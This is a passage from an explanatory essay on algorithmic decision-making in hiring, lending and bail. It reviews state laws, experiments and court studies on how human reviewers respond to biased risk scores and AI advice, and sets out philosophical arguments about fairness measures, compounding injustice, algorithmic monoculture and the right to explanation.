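|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that materially influence a decision | Those that replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making |
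| Before the decision | Notice | Notice, and in many cases a right to opt out |
| After the decision | Explanation of an unfavourable result, correction of wrong data and human review | Explanation on request |
| Human review | For unfavourable decisions, where commercially reasonable | A business can offer an appeal to a human instead of the opt-out |
| Assessment of the system | Dropped from the 2024 law | Risk assessment |

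People in California may be able to opt out of an automated decision, while those in Colorado can mainly challenge it afterwards. California's opt-out has important exceptions. An employer need not offer it for hiring decisions if the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, so the applicant still faces the problem of proving bias.

California's definition also lets a business avoid the rules on automated decisions if a person understands the system's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Workday's statement that its customers keep full control of hiring suggests how companies might use this exception. Colorado's wording is harder to avoid, because software can influence a decision even when a recruiter formally makes it. Under both laws, as under Article 22, much of an applicant's protection depends on whether a human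 reviewer notices that a score is wrong.

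## Experiments and surveys on human review and public judgment

Laws that require human review assume that a reviewer can recognize a biased recommendation and will correct it. In laboratory experiments, biased recommendations often influenced people's decisions. Judges in real courts overrode risk scores much more readily, but for their own reasons, and their overrides protected some defendants and disadvantaged others.

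### Choosing applicants with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 jobs, half of them well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were White men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In each remaining round, the participant had chosen three of the four qualified applicants and so had favoured one racial group by two to one.

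Participants received no advice in the first round. In the others, they saw recommendations that the researchers had written but presented as coming from an AI system. The moderate bias was either the same as the researchers had measured in real language models or equally strong in the opposite direction. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| Advice | Recommendations favouring White applicants | Participants favouring White applicants |
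|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Only White applicants recommended | 100% | 90% |
| No White applicants recommended | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. Even someone who followed the advice completely had to choose one applicant who was not White, so the 90% figure means that each White applicant had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about a 55% chance. Without advice, everyone had about a 75% chance. The lower rate is 58% of the higher one, well below the four-fifths threshold.

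Participants who said that the recommendations were not important to them were still influenced by some of them. Extreme advice that matched common stereotypes, by favouring White men for well-paid jobs and other men for poorly paid ones, shifted these participants' choices by only 4 percentage points on average. Equally extreme advice that ran against the stereotypes shifted them by 49 points. This may be because people recognize a familiar prejudice more easily.

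Wilson and colleagues also report that participants chose applicants who defied the stereotypes up to 13% more often if they first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status. This is weak evidence for bias training, since no direct comparison between those who took the test before screening and those who took it after was statistically significant.

The experiment made the advice easy to follow. The applicants were equally good, so participants could use the advice to break a tie, and their pay did not depend on whom they chose. Participants might have resisted advice that favoured a weaker applicant. But real recruiters also face close choices and short deadlines.

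### Professionals who knew about the bias

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring or lending decisions for a living, and told them about the bias. The researchers had earlier asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which players could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums or repaid more money.

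About a third of the professionals received no advice. Another third received advice from a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest received advice from a "fair" model that left out both, though it could still have used proxies such as income. The researchers told the professionals which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

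The professionals followed both models to the same limited extent. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following either model.

Yet this weak influence was enough to change the direction of the bias. Without advice, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared when they had advice from the fair model, and they favoured men when the advice came from the generic model. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

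Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their prejudices. The evidence for this is mixed, because participants' stated preferences affected their choices equally whether they had the fair model, the generic model or no model. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

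### Risk scores and lay judgments

A person can also add bias to a score that does not use race. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) gave 554 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, descriptions of 25 defendants each. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested if released before trial, and were paid more for accurate estimates. The researchers could check the estimates because courts had released all of these defendants. Everyone saw the defendant's race and criminal record, and one group also saw a risk score calculated without race.

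The false positive rate was 17.7% for participants without the score and 14.8% for those with it, but would have been 10.1% using the score alone. Participants judged their own performance poorly, and the more confident ones did slightly worse. Their ratings of the score's accuracy and fairness were not significantly related to how accurate or fair it had been for the defendants they saw.

To measure the score's influence on estimates about a defendant, Green and Chen used the formula

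I = (t − c) / (r − c)

where c is the average estimate by people without the score, t is the average by people with it, and r is the score itself. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White ones. If people would have estimated a risk of 30% and the score was 40%, they would raise their estimate to 36.8% for a Black defendant and 35.4% for a White one.

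This difference is small, and seeing the score reduced false positives for both races by a similar share of the possible improvement. The remaining gap was much larger. Among people who saw the score, the false positive rate was 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for White defendants. One reason people adjusted the score upwards more often for Black defendants seems to be that they raised their estimates for defendants with long criminal records, which the score already took into account.

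A risk score can also change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, note that better predictions do not guarantee better decisions when officials must balance risk against other goals. The abstract for a NeurIPS talk on their experiments, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, reports that participants shown risk scores became more averse to risk. A judge who reacted this way might jail more people even if the score made the judge's predictions more accurate.

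### Scores in real courts

In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for nonviolent felony offenders. It recommended alternatives to jail or prison for roughly the lowest-risk quarter of eligible offenders. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) measured the score's influence by comparing offenders just on either side of the cutoff, who were otherwise very similar. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for leniency.

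Judges departed from the score most systematically for young people. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. After Virginia adopted the score, the chance of jail or prison for offenders under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. In a simulation in which judges always followed the score, the relative increase was 15 points.

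Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. In the courts where the score influenced judges most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for White defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient towards high-scoring White defendants than high-scoring Black defendants.

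The score did not measurably reduce crime or imprisonment. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that if judges had followed the score strictly instead of using their discretion, imprisonment would have fallen but young people would have received longer sentences.

#### Randomized trials

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. Court staff gave the judge the score only in even-numbered cases. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released about 75% of defendants without cash bail both with the score (705 of 948) and without it (705 of 943). The score had no substantial effect on racial differences. Preliminary data showed signs that it made decisions more lenient for women and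 stricter for high-risk men.

Selective labels make it harder to tell whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) showed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, of whom an unknown number N would commit no crime if released without bail.

| | Without the score | With the score |
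|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, no new crime | 50 | 52 |
| Released without bail, new crime | 10 | 9 |
| Bail imposed unnecessarily | N − 50 | N − 52 |
| **All mistakes** | N − 40 | N − 43 |

In this example, the score prevents three mistakes whatever N is, because random assignment makes N about the same in both groups. In the real data, seeing the score did not change the judge's error rate. The judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge could not see the score and 24.5% when the judge could. Following the score alone tended to give worse results than the judge's decisions, mainly because it led to bail for more people who would not have offended. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

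In Utah, the same score had more effect. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 9,855 cases in which judges decided from written files without a hearing. These judges were harsher than the score. When the score favoured release without bail, the judges still required bail in about 80% of cases if they had not seen it and 72% if they had. Overall, seeing the score raised the share of people released without bail from about 18% to 24%. The Utah judges may have relied on the score more because they heard from neither the defendant nor any lawyers. The increase in releases does not show whether the judges chose the right people to release.

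### Why the findings conflict

The advice had the most influence when people had little else to guide them. In the résumé experiment, it distinguished between equally good applicants. The European professionals, by contrast, had their own preferences and a financial reason to choose well, and the Wisconsin judge had a police affidavit and could hear from lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

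Judges' decisions can also affect their careers, a pressure that no online experiment can reproduce. Several Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than jailing someone who would not have. A low risk score may protect a judge from some political criticism for leniency.

The laboratory researchers knew how biased their advice was and could see whether people corrected it, whereas the court researchers measured what happened when judges saw a score, without planting a known bias in it. The Wisconsin result therefore doesn't show that judges can detect prejudice in a score, because a judge who largely ignores a biased score avoids copying its mistakes without noticing them.

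### When required oversight shifts the blame

Ben Green, who ran the lay experiments with Chen, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He says most evidence suggests that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. Yet in his view the requirement makes governments feel safe adopting flawed systems, and it makes the companies that sell them and the policymakers who choose them less accountable. If a caseworker approves a wrong fraud flag, the agency can blame the caseworker, who may have had ten minutes and no way to check the model. Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use a system, and to submit that evidence to public review.

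Individual reviewers may also see too few cases to detect bias. Suppose a system refuses 30% of men and 36% of equally qualified women. A reviewer who handles 50 cases of each would see about 15 refusals of men and 18 of women. Even if the system treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large against women about 30% of the time. The reviewer could therefore examine every file carefully and still miss the pattern, while an analyst with 5,000 cases of each would easily detect it.

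It is also hard to prove that a review failed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a court could not show that a machine swayed an overseer without knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, the company that built the system and the employer using it may disagree about what is fair. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only practical form of proof for now.

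Green's argument is strongest for reviewers who see little beyond the score. The Wisconsin judge made fewer mistakes than the score, and the Virginia judges shielded many young offenders from the effects of the score used there. All of these judges had the authority to disagree with the score. The Wisconsin judge also had information that the score lacked, and the Virginia judges could weigh an established principle against theirs. It may also help reviewers to know what to look for. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on AI recommendations once they noticed the bias. But the uneven leniency in Virginia shows that an organization should also compare its reviewers' overrides between groups.

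### Which fairness measure do people prefer?

Since no score can satisfy every fairness measure when base rates differ, some researchers have asked the public which measure matters most. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) showed participants pairs of algorithms and asked which discriminated more. Software chose each new pair based on the participant's earlier answers, to find the measure that best fitted their choices. Demographic parity fitted best in a criminal risk scenario and a medical risk scenario. It still fitted best when the researchers explained the alternatives and did the calculations for participants, so people were probably not choosing it just because it is simple.

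In 2020, Galen Harrison and colleagues asked 502 people on Mechanical Turk to compare two models for bail decisions, each of which equalized one property between Black and White defendants but left another unequal. People tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. However, no preference was overwhelming, and a sizeable minority strongly favoured each side of every trade-off. Even when most participants considered a model fair, they did not agree that it was better than a human judge.

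The wording of the task matters a great deal. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018) describes two men, one White and one Black, who each want a $50,000 loan and differ only in race and repayment rate (70% and 40%, for example). Participants judged different ways of dividing $50,000 between them and tended to prefer dividing it in proportion to the repayment rates, which in this example would give the men about $31,800 and $18,200. A court can't divide a decision about jail this way, so the result is weak evidence of what people consider fair in bail decisions.

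Incentives can also affect survey answers. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) asked people whether it was fair to rate one defendant "high-risk" and another "low-risk". It concludes that comparisons between defendants should consider age and sex but not race. The researchers paid bonuses for answers that matched common sense, so some participants may have reported what they expected others to think.

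### Outrage, trust and the demand for appeal

People seem to judge discrimination less harshly when software is responsible. In eight studies published in 2022, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues described companies that discriminated against women in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had, mainly because they thought an algorithm was less likely to have a prejudiced motive. They were also less willing to hold the company legally liable. An employer that automates a prejudiced practice might therefore avoid some of the protest that would otherwise force it to change, even though rejected applicants suffer the same loss.

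*People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people considered an assessment less fair if they thought an algorithm had made it, even when it was identical to a human one. This is compatible with the previous finding, since people can distrust a procedure without blaming anyone for prejudice.

Large surveys show the same distrust. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 US adults about employers using AI to make final hiring decisions, and 71% were opposed and 7% in favour. Fewer opposed using AI to review applications, with 41% opposed and 28% in favour. In April 2025, Pew reported that 55% of 5,410 adults surveyed were highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI.

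The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute twice surveyed the British public about uses of AI such as assessing loans and welfare claims, and asked what would make people more comfortable with AI. In the first survey, published in 2023, 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human. In the second, published in 2025 with 3,513 respondents, 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62%.

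These answers are good evidence about legitimacy. A government that offers no appeal can expect many people to reject its system, however accurate it is. But *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects to research that treats people's intuitions as the standard for judging mathematical definitions of fairness. Participants may share the prejudices an audit is supposed to find, and few of them will face the decision they are judging. If a welfare system wrongly investigates 2% of the population, the other 98% could approve of it without suffering any of the harm.

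## Moral arguments about judging people by prediction

Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have argued about whether it is right to judge people by prediction, because opinion surveys can't settle the question. Most of their arguments also depend on factual claims, some of which are uncertain.

### Statistics about other people

*Differences That Make a Difference* gives the example of an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children. An employer doubts her because women on average leave sooner, and she objects, "Don't judge me by my group!" Philosophers call the employer's reasoning statistical discrimination. The law generally forbids employers to use sex this way, but the same complaint arises over features the law doesn't protect, such as a postcode.

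Suppose the employer has accurate records of 1,000 women and 1,000 men it hired. The table shows how many left within two years.

| | Women who left | Men who left |
|---|---|---|
| Previous job lasted five years or more | 40 of 400 = 10% | 70 of 700 = 10% |
| Previous job was shorter | 260 of 600 = 43% | 130 of 300 = 43% |
| Everyone | 300 of 1,000 = 30% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |

A prediction that the applicant has a 30% chance of leaving is accurate in the sense that 30% of the women left. It is also unflattering, and it is needlessly crude if she spent six years in her last job, because only 10% of people with that history left, and sex made no difference among them.

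Some critics reject such reasoning altogether. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1942 that a delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of such delinquents reoffend. Allport thought the delinquent's chances depend on the pattern of his own life. Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011 that if treating people as individuals meant avoiding statistics, nobody could do it, because all judgments about people rely on generalizations. The 10% figure in the table, for example, is also a statistic about other people.

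Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, accepts that people must generalize and makes a narrower argument:

1. People shape their own lives through their choices, and respecting them as individuals means respecting this.
2. Such respect requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of a person's choices when it is relevant and reasonably available.
3. An employer who looks only at an applicant's sex ignores that evidence.
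4. The employer therefore fails to treat her as an individual, even if the generalization about women is true.

On this view the employer may use the 10% figure, because it reflects her decision to stay in a job. Lippert-Rasmussen would ask the employer to use all the relevant information it can reasonably get, including information that doesn't concern her choices. The difference matters for automated systems because a developer could use every available feature and still give people little credit for what they chose to do. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Hardt and Kim, who found that models in many domains are hardly more accurate than models based only on people's circumstances.

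Both views depend on whether the generalization is true and whether better evidence is available at a reasonable cost. Treating people more individually isn't always fairer. For example, airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that people see this uniform treatment as fair.

### When past injustice made someone a worse risk

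Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, describes a man called Darnell who earns less than he should because employers discriminated against him as a Black man. His low pay may also have damaged his credit record. A lender now considers refusing him a loan, and its data about him are correct. Hellman's argument is roughly this:

1. A person compounds an injustice by making its harm worse while taking the injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason for acting.
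2. If an action would compound an injustice, that is a moral reason against it.
3. Refusing Darnell because of his income or credit record would compound the discrimination he suffered.
4. The lender therefore has a moral reason not to refuse him.

Other reasons can outweigh this one, and Hellman accepts that it may help only applicants who fall just short of the usual standard. She considers it decisive when a life insurer wants to charge a woman more because she is a victim of domestic abuse. An insurer that was alone in not charging victims more might lose customers to cheaper rivals, so Hellman suggests a law may be necessary. Using more data may not help Darnell, because discrimination can also affect his health and his chances of marrying, which a model might use in place of income.

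Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. Suppose a state refuses a prisoner early release because a personality test shows he is prone to violence, and he would have scored better had he not been abused as a child. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes him only what it owes others who are equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous. The insurance case seems worse to Eidelson because the insurer, by profiting from what abuse predicts, appears to treat the abuse as acceptable. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks these cases are better explained by a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off.

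Eidelson's own objection to accurate predictions is that hiring the best applicants would prolong existing racial disadvantage, even if the employer's predictions were perfect. When disadvantage follows racial lines, employers learn to use race as a sign of poor skills, and people who expect rejection have less reason to acquire skills. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks then spread the damage.

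The views give different answers about who has a complaint.

| Reason for refusing someone | Compounding injustice (Hellman) | Extra harm to the unjustly worse off (Lippert-Rasmussen) | Patterned inequality (Eidelson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income caused by racial discrimination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equally low income caused by an illness that was nobody's fault | Not clearly; she leaves misfortune open | Only if being worse off is itself unjust | Only if such refusals fall mainly on a disadvantaged social group |
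| An unnecessary height rule that excludes many women | No | Only if the person is unjustly worse off | Yes |

Hellman replied to Eidelson that their intuitions may differ. Eidelson's objection seems right for criteria that would matter in any society, such as a tendency to violence. But a lender that refuses Darnell makes him worse off, and on all three views the lender has some reason to hesitate.

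These views also depend on different facts. Hellman's requires evidence that injustice caused the applicant's disadvantage, although she thinks a lender can act on the best evidence it has and give the reason less weight when the cause is uncertain. The credit study by Bakker and colleagues linked much of the variation between hometowns to childhood surroundings, but it could not show how much of any one person's score came from injustice. Eidelson's view requires evidence that different decisions would improve matters. He acknowledges that looser mortgage criteria could harm Black borrowers if many of them then lost their homes.

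### Are algorithms better than the people they replace?

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, defend algorithms as a way to expose discrimination. They argue that it is hard to prove why a person made a decision, because people can hide their reasons or not know them. An algorithm's designers, by contrast, must specify what it predicts and which data it uses. If the law requires them to keep records of these choices and let investigators examine them, investigators can find discrimination that they would miss in human decisions. At St George's, for example, Collier was able to have the program score the same applicant as a white man and as a non-white woman, which nobody could do with a selector at another medical school.

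Another long-standing argument for statistical prediction is its accuracy. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners by adding up points for 21 simple factors, such as whether they had held a job. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, only one committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of 25 men who had fewer than five. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected similar studies in 1954 and concluded that statistical rules were seldom worse than expert judgment. Recht reports that in a 2000 review of 136 comparisons, statistical or other mechanical rules were clearly more accurate in 46%, human experts were clearly more accurate in less than 6%, and the rest were close.

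Recht thinks the result follows almost automatically from how researchers score the contest. Suppose that a share q of people with identical records reoffend, and a forecaster gives each of them a probability p. The average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is lowest when p = q. If 30% reoffend, a rule that predicts 30% for everyone has an error of 0.21. A judge who predicts 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half, without being able to tell them apart, has an error of 0.25. The judge can do better only with useful information that is missing from the records. In Meehl's example, a table predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer notices that he has broken his leg.

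Average accuracy also leaves out other things a decision maker may value, such as the leniency that Virginia's judges showed young offenders. And a rule can seem accurate because it copies prejudiced decisions, as the St George's program did.

Critics of the case for algorithms point to scale, secrecy and incentives. A flawed model can make the same mistake at thousands of companies, while a prejudiced recruiter harms the applicants of one. Wang and colleagues describe a tool that Epic sold to hundreds of US hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 study found 0.63. Wang and colleagues also object that an agency that buys such a tool hands part of its policymaking to a profit-seeking company. Scientific American's *The Harm That Data Do* adds that replacing human discretion removes corrective feedback from the people affected.

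Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues say that the benefits require safeguards, and none of this refutes them. Their argument does depend on outsiders having access to the system, the skill to test it and some power to change it. But Workday can keep its bias tests confidential, and Rotterdam wrote code for a bias test that it never ran.

### Should some predictions be presumed illegitimate?

Wang and colleagues object to a whole class of systems, which they call predictive optimization. These systems use machine learning to predict a person's future, and someone then uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. One example is a model that admits students according to their predicted grades. The term does not cover a fixed cutoff on a test score or a model trained to copy admissions officers.

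The researchers read 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight with serious consequences. They then checked each against seven objections.

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be about to drop out only because of a move to another city, so help with studying would achieve little |
| The model predicts the wrong thing | Courts care about crime, but the data record arrests |
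| The training data do not match the people judged | Some places that use the Public Safety Assessment have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending found in its training data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS, with access to 137 features, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise |
| Technical fixes do not remove the causes of group differences | Equalizing error rates does nothing about unequal schooling |
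| Proper appeals use up the time the system saves | Defendants cannot correct the criminal history that COMPAS uses |
| People adapt to the system | Giving kidneys to the patients likely to live longest with them could discourage patients from looking after their own |

Developers justify these systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues argue that a system that breaks these promises is illegitimate. They also argue that the seven flaws recur and that technical changes can't easily remove them. They conclude that people should presume these systems illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. At present, critics usually have to prove that a system does harm.

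Wang and colleagues' evidence is mostly direct for COMPAS but only partial or circumstantial for all seven objections to a life insurance model. They plausibly blame this partly on companies' secrecy, but secrecy isn't evidence that the flaws exist. Their findings about eight prominent systems are a good reason to question the next one, but weaker grounds for predicting that it will fail.

The obvious reply is that the alternatives make mistakes too. If judges wrongly jail 80 people a year and a model would wrongly jail 50, then each year the court waits for the model's developer to gather evidence, 30 more people are wrongly jailed. Amsterdam's caseworkers also had biases, and fixed rules can be crude or favour groups with political influence. Wang and colleagues partly accept this point, saying that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, either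 leaves the flaws in place or causes other serious harm.

One alternative Wang and colleagues suggest is a partial lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Suppose a college has 1,000 qualified applicants for 100 places, and 60% of the applicants would graduate if admitted. A lottery would give each applicant the same 10% chance of a place. If 65% of the 100 applicants the model ranks highest would graduate, the college would have about five fewer graduates with a lottery than with the model. If 90% of those 100 would graduate, it would have about 30 fewer. The case for the lottery therefore depends on how well anyone can predict success. Wang and colleagues accept that lotteries may be unsuitable for bail.

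Human reviewers can reduce the effect of an arbitrary choice between models. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions, in which reviewers' decisions did not systematically depend on which of two model scores they saw. According to the paper, this result does not answer the wider argument of Wang and colleagues or show that the reviewers provided effective oversight.

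### Rejection by everyone at once

Suppose that several people named Jamila happened to default in a lender's training data, so its model learns to rate applicants with that name as riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to explain an argument that Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made in 2022. If the name has no connection to race or another protected attribute, Creel and Hellman do not consider one lender's arbitrary mistake a moral problem in itself, because a new applicant named Jamila can apply to another lender. But if every lender uses the same model, or models trained on the same data, she can't borrow at all, and shutting her out of an important opportunity for no good reason may wrong her.

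If ten lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good borrowers, and their mistakes are independent, a good borrower has about a one in ten million chance (0.2¹⁰) of being refused by all ten. If the lenders share one model, that chance is 20%. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any one lender would not reveal the difference.

In 2022 Rishi Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems made independent mistakes. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of applicants, the expected share is 4%. If both wrongly refuse the same 12%, the ratio is 3. In their experiments, training models on the same data reliably raised this ratio, while building different models on the same general model had mixed effects.

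In 2023 Connor Toups, Bommasani and colleagues studied systems for text, images and speech, using eleven datasets. Some people got a wrong result from every system available. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

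This is good evidence that separate systems fail the same people, but most of it comes from tasks such as recognizing speech or answering test questions. It doesn't show how many job applicants or borrowers are rejected everywhere. Employers that buy the same software may use different criteria, and they have different jobs to fill. Human employers can share a prejudice too, so the right comparison is with the exclusion that already exists.

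Shared systems may even help some applicants. In a mathematical model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, more applicants get their first choice of employer when all employers use the same evaluation, because an applicant whom one employer wants is likely to have offers from the others. But the employers hire less suitable people. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to decisions, so that the same person isn't rejected every time. This makes most sense for applicants near the cutoff, because their scores give little reason to prefer one to another.

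### Equality that makes people worse off

Some methods for making a model fairer help nobody. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue that many fairness measures require only that a gap between groups be closed, and that developers often close it by making the model worse for the better-served group or for everyone, which philosophers call levelling down. They also argue that equality achieved this way needs a justification that researchers rarely give.

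Suppose a screening program finds 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B, and each group has 100 people with cancer. A developer could achieve equal opportunity by making the program miss 20 more cancers in group A, but this would help no one in group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell would instead set a minimum standard for every group. With a minimum of 80%, the developer would have to make the program find ten more cancers in group B, perhaps by accepting more false alarms there or collecting better data.

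A rule for balancing fairness against accuracy does not necessarily prevent levelling down. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues for valuing an algorithm by a weighted sum of the two. In the cancer example, take accuracy to be the average share of cancers found and fairness to be 1 minus the gap between the groups. If w is the weight on fairness, the values are

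original program: (1 − w) × 0.80 + w × 0.80 = 0.80

levelled-down program: (1 − w) × 0.70 + w × 1.00 = 0.70 + 0.30w

The levelled-down program scores higher whenever w is above one third, so a hospital that cared equally about fairness and accuracy would choose it, even though it misses 20 more cancers. The hospital could avoid this by measuring fairness differently, for example by how well the program works for the worse-served group.

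Some egalitarians reply that equality has value in itself, even when it benefits nobody, but that other values can outweigh it. This position is consistent, though it gives a cancer patient in group A little reason to accept a missed diagnosis. A practical defence seems more promising. If a company may not sell its program until it works equally well for both groups, it has a reason to improve the results for group B. This assumes that the results can be improved and that patients can safely wait.

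The objection has less force when places are limited. If an employer has ten jobs, giving one to a woman instead of a man makes her better off and him worse off, which is redistribution. A bail court is different because it can release more people from one group without jailing anyone from another. People need to know how each group fared before and after the change to criticize or defend an equal result, and developers leave this out when they publish only the size of the gap.

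### What an explanation is for

Kate Vredenburgh defended a moral right to explanation in 2022. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she bases it on what she calls informed self-advocacy. The argument runs as follows:

1. People have a strong interest in being able to look after their own interests when institutions make important decisions about them.
2. To do so, they must know beforehand how the institution will decide, so that they can plan, and afterwards how it did decide, so that they can correct mistakes.
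3. Without explanations, they often can't know either.
4. Institutions therefore owe them explanations.

Wang and colleagues illustrate both needs with an imaginary state that replaces the minimum driving age with a model that predicts each teenager's risk of an accident. Families can't plan when to buy a car or whether to move further from school, because nobody knows when a teenager will qualify. Teenagers the state refuses can appeal, but they don't know what to dispute.

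Critics answer that human judgment is hard to explain too. A loan officer may not know why an applicant seemed unreliable, and may invent a reason afterwards. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold algorithms to an unfairly high standard of transparency, while Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a higher standard for algorithms in 2022. Vredenburgh's argument can avoid part of this dispute because it concerns institutions. A bank can publish its criteria and check the facts in an applicant's file, whether a person or a model decides.

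Explanations may also make a system less accurate or easier to manipulate. The loss of accuracy can be small. Wang and colleagues report that FICO, a US credit scoring company, found complex models only slightly better than simple ones and kept the simple ones because people could interpret them. Manipulation is a more serious concern when an applicant can change an answer without changing anything that matters. For example, COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people need rough treatment, and a defendant who knew how the answers counted could give the safer answer.

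The right to an explanation is less useful when a person can't act on the explanation. If a lender correctly counted a borrower's age or her parents' poverty, she can't change the result, but she may still want to know so that she can object to the rule. To show that the rule is unfair to a group, she would still need data on other people.
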